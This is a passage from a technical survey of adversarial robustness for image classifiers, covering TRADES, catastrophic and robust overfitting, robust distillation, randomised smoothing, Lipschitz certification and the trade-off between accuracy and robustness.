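robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a class boundary, so an attacker can push them across it.

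They constructed an example in which the two parts conflict. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of the edge of its stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

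Their method, TRADES, minimises

E[ J(F(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(F(x), F(x + δ)) ]

F(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer is correct. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) balances the two terms. At β = 0 this is ordinary training, and as β grows without limit, the solution in the striped example approaches the constant classifier.

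The table shows the effect of β on a CIFAR-10 network (a ResNet-18) under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5 points. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, the same change raises robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy falls less on MNIST because the task is easier.

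With a larger network, TRADES at β = 1 had a clean accuracy of 88.6% and a robust accuracy of 49.1%. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues did slightly worse on both under the same attack, with 87.3% and 47.0%. At β = 6, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6%, and increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy only to 56.4%. An earlier method that smooths the network's response to random noise, without searching for the worst δ, had a clean accuracy of 94.6% but a robust accuracy of 0.15%.

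The choice of attack affects measured robustness here too. The β = 6 network kept 81.2% accuracy under the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that Zhang and colleagues ran, and that result alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was.

### Collapse in fast training

PGD makes training slow, so researchers have tried using a single attack step, as in FGSM. This can fail completely at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images learned to classify those images correctly but had no robustness against PGD. They explained that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network can overfit. The single step always lands at the edge of the budget, so a network can be right at the original image and at that edge but wrong in between. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear, and FGSM then finds nearly the same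 examples as PGD.

This collapse is known as catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows how it depends on the budget. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack of CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each tested at the budget it was trained with. "Free" training updates the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass. Gradient alignment penalises a network whose gradient changes direction within the budget.

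| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 40.2% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 44.8% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| PGD with 10 steps | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.5% |

Free training seems a reasonable trade-off at a perturbation size of 8/255 but is useless at 16/255. Anyone who monitored training only with the one-step attack it uses could miss the collapse in robustness.

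### Overfitting of robust accuracy

If training with PGD goes on too long, accuracy on attacked test images starts to decline from its peak, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) measures this decline, called robust overfitting, as the difference between the best accuracy under PGD during training and the accuracy under PGD at the end.

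*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) connects the decline to a consistent subset of training images that a given network cannot learn to classify robustly. If the network is trained with confident labels for these images, it memorises accidental noise in them, and this noise eventually overpowers the useful patterns it has learned. One remedy is to stop training at the peak. A large supply of new images should also help, since a network has less chance to memorise an image it sees only once.

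### Perturbations of another kind

Adversarial training with one norm and budget prepares a network only for perturbations within that budget. An L∞ budget of 8/255 covers every perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.031, because no single pixel channel can change by more than the total length. But the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one channel of one pixel by 0.5, about sixteen times the largest change allowed in the L∞ training.

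Some protection does carry over to perturbations measured in a different norm. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and it still had fairly good accuracy against L2 perturbations of length 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people. They tested this only with PGD, so a different attack might have lowered accuracy further. Under L∞ attacks, the same network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

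Training a network against several norms at once can lower its accuracy on clean images. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The one trained only against L1 perturbations, which are limited in the total size of their changes, classifies 87.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.7% for the one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations. The training methods also differed, so the extra norms may not account for the whole gap.

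None of these norms bounds the changes that fog makes to an image. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs under heavy artificial fog, while three L∞-trained networks were 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% accurate. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions in the same test set.

### The rise in robust accuracy

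On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 has risen from 44% for the 2017 network to about 74%. The table shows selected entries from the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. The numbers in a network name such as WideResNet-28-10 give the network's depth and its width relative to a narrow standard version.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
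|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million generated | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated by a better model | 93.3% | 70.7% |
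| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

More data helped at least as much as larger networks. In 2020, additional photographs raised the robust accuracy of the same large architecture by almost 9 points. A year later, a small PreActResNet-18 trained with generated images was more robust than that large network was without extra data. Unlabelled images are useful because the second term of TRADES compares the network's predictions for an image and its perturbed version, which requires no label. Generated images come from diffusion models like those used for purification, and they allow training on far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

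The 73.7% belongs to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. MeanSparse, a modified version of a similar network, is second on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 73.1%. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.3%. The higher figure may be the AutoAttack result and the lower one the result of a stronger attack, since the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* took from the leaderboard for this budget is more recent than 2024.

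On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the 30 robust models counted in *VanillaBench* average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy. Newer and larger designs have also helped there. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the larger Swin-L withstood AutoAttack much better than the robust ResNet-50.

### The cost of adversarial training

Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training step with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step, and Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Once trained, the network runs as fast as any other of its size, whereas a purifier adds computation for every image.

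Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, and *VanillaBench* measures the loss by comparing each robust model with an ordinary one. When there is a published ordinary result for exactly the same architecture, robust models lose an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget and 4.0 at an L2 budget of 0.5. The loss is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 comparison is wrong about 4% of the time, so losing 8 points roughly triples its error rate.

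The leading robust models do better than these averages but still lose some clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the figures are 77.9% and 91.0%, though this gap also reflects differences in architecture. Two hybrid systems on the leaderboard recover some of the loss on CIFAR-10 by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. They reach 95.2% clean accuracy and 68% to 70% robust accuracy.

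### Can scale close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. One of them has the form

L = A/N^p + B/D^q + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, p and q are positive constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. E depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, but the fit puts it above zero even if they match perfectly.

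According to the formulas, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the generated images are good, and the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about one point more robust. Training with more computation then produced the 73.7%.

The team forecasts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% with further scaling, and that reaching its estimate of human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. The record network took over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends up to a billion times beyond anything the team tried. The exact figure is not very reliable, but even if it is off by a lot, the computation would still be out of reach.

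Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack, to see whether the 90% limit reflects the networks or the test. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones. On average, they matched the original label for about 64% of the attacked versions, about 25 percentage points less than for the clean ones. If people would get the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

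The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because neither the people nor GPT-4, which also took part, could reliably identify the original class. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong class as the network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. However, the team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing them could only raise its score. Some of the images it assigned to their original class may have been invalid too. The human estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only three raters, all from the research team.

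With the invalid images removed, the network still scores 17 points below people. The flawed test explains part of the shortfall from 100%, and better data and training may reduce the rest. But the scaling results suggest that scaling up the current method will not eliminate it.

### Passing robustness to a smaller network

Large robust networks are impractical on a phone or another device with little computing power. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used distillation to transfer their robustness to small ones. Their method, ARD, trains the student to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean original. It minimises

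E[ α · T² · KL(S(x + δ), R(x)) + (1 − α) · J(S(x), y) ]

S and R are the probabilities of the student and the robust teacher at temperature T, and KL measures how much they differ. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. PGD chooses δ to raise the student's loss on the correct label. The second term trains the student to classify clean images correctly, but the team usually set α = 1, which removes it. The teacher is given only clean images, so its outputs can be computed once and stored.

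Defensive distillation used an ordinary teacher and trained the student only on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues tested the effect of changing each of these choices, using ResNet-18 teachers and a small student network, MobileNetV2. The table gives the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Images shown to the student | Ordinary teacher | Adversarially trained teacher |
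|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| Attacked | 44.6% | 50.2% |

Distilling from an ordinary teacher on clean images, as in defensive distillation, gave no robustness, because the teacher was not robust and the student was not trained on adversarial examples. Temperature made little difference. A student distilled from the robust teacher on clean images had a robust accuracy of 35.4% at T = 1 and 38.7% at T = 100.

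The table also shows that most of ARD's robustness comes from training on attacked images. A student trained on them with an ordinary teacher reached 44.6% robust accuracy, and the robust teacher added less than 6 points. Adversarial training of the same small network without a teacher gave 46.9%, so ARD improved on it by about 3 points, while clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.5%. On CIFAR-100, with a larger teacher, the improvement was nearly 5 points, from 22.8% to 27.6%.

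Some students became more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 teacher had 44.5% robust accuracy, while the ResNet-18 distilled from it had 51.2%, and the student's clean accuracy was 3 points higher. But the teacher was less robust than the much smaller MobileNetV2 trained the same way, so it may not have been a good example of adversarial training. Robust overfitting may have caused this, since training continued for 200 passes through the data. If so, part of ARD's gain came from preventing that overfitting.

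The figures held up under 1,000 steps of PGD and under 100 random restarts, but they predate AutoAttack, which might lower them. They are also modest by later standards. The PreActResNet-18 trained on generated images in 2021, which is similar in size to the ResNet-18, had 58.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

ARD saves computation when the student is used, but not when it is trained. With a large WideResNet teacher, the student had about 5% as many weights and needed 1.4% as many multiplications per image. Training it took 41 hours on one graphics card, the same as adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took 5 hours. A faster version of ARD, which uses the shortcut from free training, also took about 5 hours and reached a robust accuracy of 37.1%, compared with 23.1% for free training without a teacher.

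### Choosing the teacher

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled on clean images, a WideResNet with a robust accuracy of 45.8% produced a student with 5.5%, while the slightly less robust ResNet-18 produced one with 38.2%. The WideResNet's student had a clean accuracy of 92.5%, 8 points above its teacher's. This suggests that the teacher was so confident on its own training images that its soft labels were almost the same as hard ones, so the student learned what it would have learned from ordinary training.

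ARD reduced this problem, but later work on distillation with attacked images found that it persists. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* compared a range of teachers and found that some of the most robust produced poor students. Sorting the results by the teacher's architecture showed no consistent trend, which counts against the common explanation that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher.

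Lee and Chung attribute this to the same unlearnable images that they say cause robust overfitting. A teacher that is confident on these images makes the student memorise them, while an uncertain teacher lets it learn from the rest. They prove this in a theoretical model and report that the teacher's uncertainty on such images predicts the student's robustness well. This is a reason to check how a teacher behaves on the hardest images before choosing it for its leaderboard score.

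## Defences that come with a proof

Robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof about a single image that no perturbation shorter than a stated radius R changes the classifier's output:

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a method may fail to certify an image that is robust. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and certifies 60 of those, and an attack fools it on 15 of the 90. Its true robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75%, because 15 images have neither a proof nor a successful attack.

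### Voting over noisy copies

The certification method that works with the largest networks is randomised smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius it can guarantee. It starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the image. To certify an image, the computer does the following:

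1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image with f and note the most common class, say cat.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for cat.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f labels a noisy copy as a cat. The chance that p is too high must be at most 0.1%.
4. If p is above ½, return "cat" with the L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. If the network classifies about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as cats, p is 0.99. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

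### Why the radius holds

An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f cannot classify almost all of one cloud as "cat" and almost none of the other.

Cohen and colleagues made this exact by looking for the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" with probability p around x, they asked which one does so least often around x + δ. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because this puts all of its wrong answers on the side towards which the cloud moves. If p is 0.99, the boundary must be 2.33σ away from x. Moving the cloud towards it lowers the probability of "cat" to

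Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ).

With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.25 can, at worst, lower the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.91, and one of length 0.50 can lower it to 0.63. At length 0.58 the worst-case probability is ½, so "cat" may lose its majority.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so the base classifier can have any design or size. It also does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. No one can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same vote share and changes its answer just beyond R.

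### From the L2 radius to pixels

Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 length of ε√3072, or about 55ε. An L2 radius of 0.58 therefore guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to 0.58/55.4 = 0.0105, or about 2.7/255, which is about a third of the usual budget of 8/255.

Covering the whole 8/255 range would require an L2 radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.25, p would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻¹² of 1, which would take roughly four trillion unanimous votes. At σ = 1, a p of 0.96 would be enough, but that much noise obscures much of the image.

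The converted guarantee is weaker for larger images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the same radius of 0.58 guarantees less than 0.4/255, or under half a brightness level. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also remain recognisable under more noise, so the defender can raise σ and certify a larger radius. An L2 certificate allows larger changes when the attacker alters only part of the image. They calculate that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 25 brightness levels to 100 pixels, or of 8 levels to 1,000 pixels.

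### Abstention and the cost of sampling

No computer can calculate a deep network's vote share exactly, so every answer from a smoothed classifier is an estimate. When a user needs only a label, Cohen and colleagues' system counts votes from fewer copies and abstains if the leading class's margin could be due to chance. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

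An attacker can exploit this to make the system abstain, because the certificate rules out a wrong label but not an abstention. A perturbation of length 0.55 is within the certified radius of 0.58, but in the worst case it lowers the cat share to about 55%. The smoothed classifier's true answer is still "cat", but 100 votes are too few to establish a lead that small, so the system abstains.

Certifying a large radius takes many copies, even if every vote is for the same class. The table shows the largest radius the method can certify in that case, at σ = 0.25 and with an error rate of 0.1%.

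| Noisy copies | Highest possible p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Certifying an image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a graphics card of the time. Labelling an ImageNet image with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates how much certified accuracy a defender loses by using fewer copies. Averaged over different radii, the loss with n copies is at most about z/√n, where z is 3.1 for an error rate of 0.1%. This bound is about 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies and 1 point for 100,000.

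*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near the image. The original proof needs no such approximation, so the reliability of the faster certificates depends on how accurate the approximation is.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that thousands of passes through the network per image take too much computation. The second objection is more serious. When the votes are unanimous, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy barely depended on the error rate they chose.

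### A denoiser with a guarantee

Smoothing gives useful radii only if the base classifier recognises noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so the guarantee still applies when f is the denoiser and classifier combined.

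Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. For each vote, their system

1. adds noise of strength σ to the image,
2. finds the time t at which the diffusion model expects that much noise, which is when (1 − α(t))/α(t) = σ² on the model's own pixel scale, and multiplies the noisy image by √α(t),
3. runs the denoiser once, and
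4. classifies the result.

Unlike DiffPure, this system has a guarantee, because it counts the votes of thousands of independent runs and applies the theorem to the count.

The team certified 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 copies each. The classifier they used has a clean accuracy of 88.6% without noise.

| Noise σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
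| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 57%. At a radius of 3.0, classifiers trained specially for smoothing had reached 23.4%, well above the 13.1% here. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.80, however robust it is, so the zeros do not mean that attacks succeed. Papers usually quote the best figure for each radius, but a defender has to choose one σ for the system and accept all the accuracies in that row of the table.

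Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser once because running it in many steps, as DiffPure does, tended to add sharp details that were not in the original. A single run gave blurrier images, which the classifier labelled correctly more often. A multi-step method that adds no new noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy. Even with a single run, 100,000 copies take two minutes at the team's speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second.

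Details invented by the denoiser cannot invalidate the certificate, but they take votes away from the correct class, which shrinks the radius or leads to an abstention or a wrong answer. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) tries to reduce this loss by using the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that no longer show their original class, then fine-tuning the classifier on the rest. It reports higher certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods at every radius tested.

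### Bounds calculated from the weights

Other methods derive a certificate from the network's weights, without sampling. Interval bound propagation follows a whole box of possible inputs through the network. Each number begins with a centre μ and a radius r, and a linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both ends of each interval. If the correct class still beats every other class at the last layer for all values in the final box, the image has a certificate.

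For the four-pixel classifier with weights (3, −2, 0, 1) and a budget of 0.03, the radius of the score is 0.03 × (3 + 2 + 0 + 1) = 0.18. FGSM shifted the score by exactly this much, so the bound is exact for a single linear layer. In deeper networks the boxes become too large, because the method bounds each value separately even when values move together. Suppose two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate over layers, so the bounds are useful only for networks trained to keep them small. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for such training build on interval bound propagation.

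*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, a training method called SABR gives 52.0% clean accuracy, 35.7% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, so the true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The record adversarially trained network scores about twice as high under attack and is far more accurate on clean images, but no proof shows how much of its robustness is real. At the smaller budget of 2/255, SABR gives 79.5% clean and 62.6% certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified results at 8/255 come from Lipschitz networks.

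A Lipschitz network has a known limit L on how fast its output can change. Moving the input by a distance d moves the list of logits by at most L·d. The gap between two logits can then shrink by at most √2·L·d, so the label is safe within the L2 radius

R = (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2·L).

For a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 and top two logits of 2.0 and 1.2, the certified radius is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. Computing it takes only one pass through the network.

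*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L for most ordinary networks, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a limit of 2 each would give an L of about a million. Designers therefore restrict every layer to a limit of 1, for example with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. They also train the network to produce large gaps between logits. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to erase it. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at comparable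 radii.

### The best certified figures

Hu and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy among Lipschitz networks. Their design, LipNeXt, has up to two billion weights. It mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the image representation, which cannot lengthen a perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with generated training images, its clean accuracy is 92.7%. On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, it raised certified accuracy from the previous 14.2% to 22.4%, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy.

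The table compares LipNeXt with the denoising system of Carlini and colleagues, who fine-tuned its classifier for CIFAR-10. The brackets show the radii at which each team measured.

| Data | LipNeXt, 2026 | Denoising and voting, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% (0.28) | 79.3% (0.25) |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% (0.42) | 65.5% (0.5) |
| ImageNet | 22.4% (1.0) | 54.3% (1.0) |

Voting does better, and in the second row it does so even at a larger radius. It benefits from large classifiers trained on additional photographs, whereas a Lipschitz network has to be built and trained under its constraint from the start. However, LipNeXt's certificates have no statistical error rate and take one pass through the network instead of thousands.

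### What the proof delivers

A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a given radius will change a classifier's answer, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every scan "healthy" would have an unlimited certified radius on every image. The radius is also measured from the image the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) constructs adversarial images that are certified as the wrong class. The perturbation that produces such an image must be at least as large as the certified radius. So if an attacker's L2 budget is below 0.58 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.58, the unaltered image would have had the same label.

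Smoothing can also make errors more likely for particular classes. Suppose a class occupies a strip 0.2 wide, with another class on both sides, and σ is 0.25. Only 31% of noisy copies of an input at the middle of the strip stay inside it, so the smoothed classifier never returns that class. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work from 2021 which found that smoothing shrinks decision regions like this and makes accuracy uneven across classes. Certified accuracy averaged over a test set can hide these differences between classes.

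A guarantee for one norm may offer little protection against other kinds of change. BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025, has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at an L2 radius of 0.42, but an L∞ attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. These figures are compatible because the L2 radius covers an L∞ change of only about 2/255. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.1 to every number leaves it easy to recognise, yet the change has an L2 length of 5.5, almost ten times the radius in the worked example. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and shifts, but each extension covers only its own family of changes, and none of these guarantees covers a sticker on a road sign.

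The guarantee from smoothing applies only to the smoothed classifier. If an engineer certifies a system with 100,000 votes and then saves time by running the base classifier once per image, the certificate does not cover the labels users receive, and the base classifier may be as easy to fool as any other network.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that calculates it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found errors that an attacker could exploit in the reference code of GloRo, a method for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. Several other certifiers estimate the Lipschitz constant L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. Stopping the procedure too early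 makes L too small and the certified radius too large. For example, an estimate of half the true value doubles the radius. Methods that approach L from above avoid this error.

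## What robustness does to decisions on ordinary inputs

A defence can withstand every known attack and still fail to improve a network's decisions on ordinary inputs, or even make them worse. Checking this requires measuring several properties on the same networks, because a change that improves one can harm another. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* for 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, including 11 pairs in which one network was trained normally and the other adversarially. The table gives the averages.

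| Property | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | under 0.05 |
| Accuracy under FGSM and PGD* | 0.12 | 0.52 | under 0.05 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images* | 0.66 | 0.62 | over 0.2 |
| Accuracy on images from other domains* | 0.60 | 0.63 | over 0.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | under 0.2 |
| Balance between classes | 0.80 | 0.78 | under 0.1 |
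| Focus on the object, not the background | 0.94 | 0.93 | over 0.2 |
| Reliance on shape, not texture | 0.29 | 0.72 | under 0.05 |

*As a share of clean accuracy.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if adversarial training had no effect. With only 11 pairs, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, so a high p-value does not show that the two kinds of network are equal.

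### Accuracy

Clean accuracy fell by 8 points in these pairs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some of this loss may be unavoidable, and proved that it is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

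With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y. The classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

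No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. In 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. Even if all the classifier's errors fall on these inputs, it misclassifies only a fifth of them, so it follows the weak features in at least four out of five such conflicts. By reversing the weak features, an attacker creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, except that the strong feature is now right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, so it classifies at most a fifth of these inputs correctly, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class. By the same calculation, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

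More training data would not remove the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, because the conflict is a property of the task. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the network had the full training set. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

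The proof applies only to tasks where no classifier is both accurate and robust. Recognising photographs may not be such a task, since people seem to recognise most photographs accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that current networks may still depend on fragile features for part of their accuracy, in which case robust training would make them less accurate.

Comparisons between different networks have given conflicting results. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet models were easier to attack. According to its fitted curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the L∞ size of a successful perturbation by about two-thirds. But Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and adversarial robustness rose together across their 326 models. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) had also reported this pattern. The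 networks in these comparisons also differ in size, design and training data, so the matched pairs are better evidence of what adversarial training itself does, and they show a loss of accuracy.

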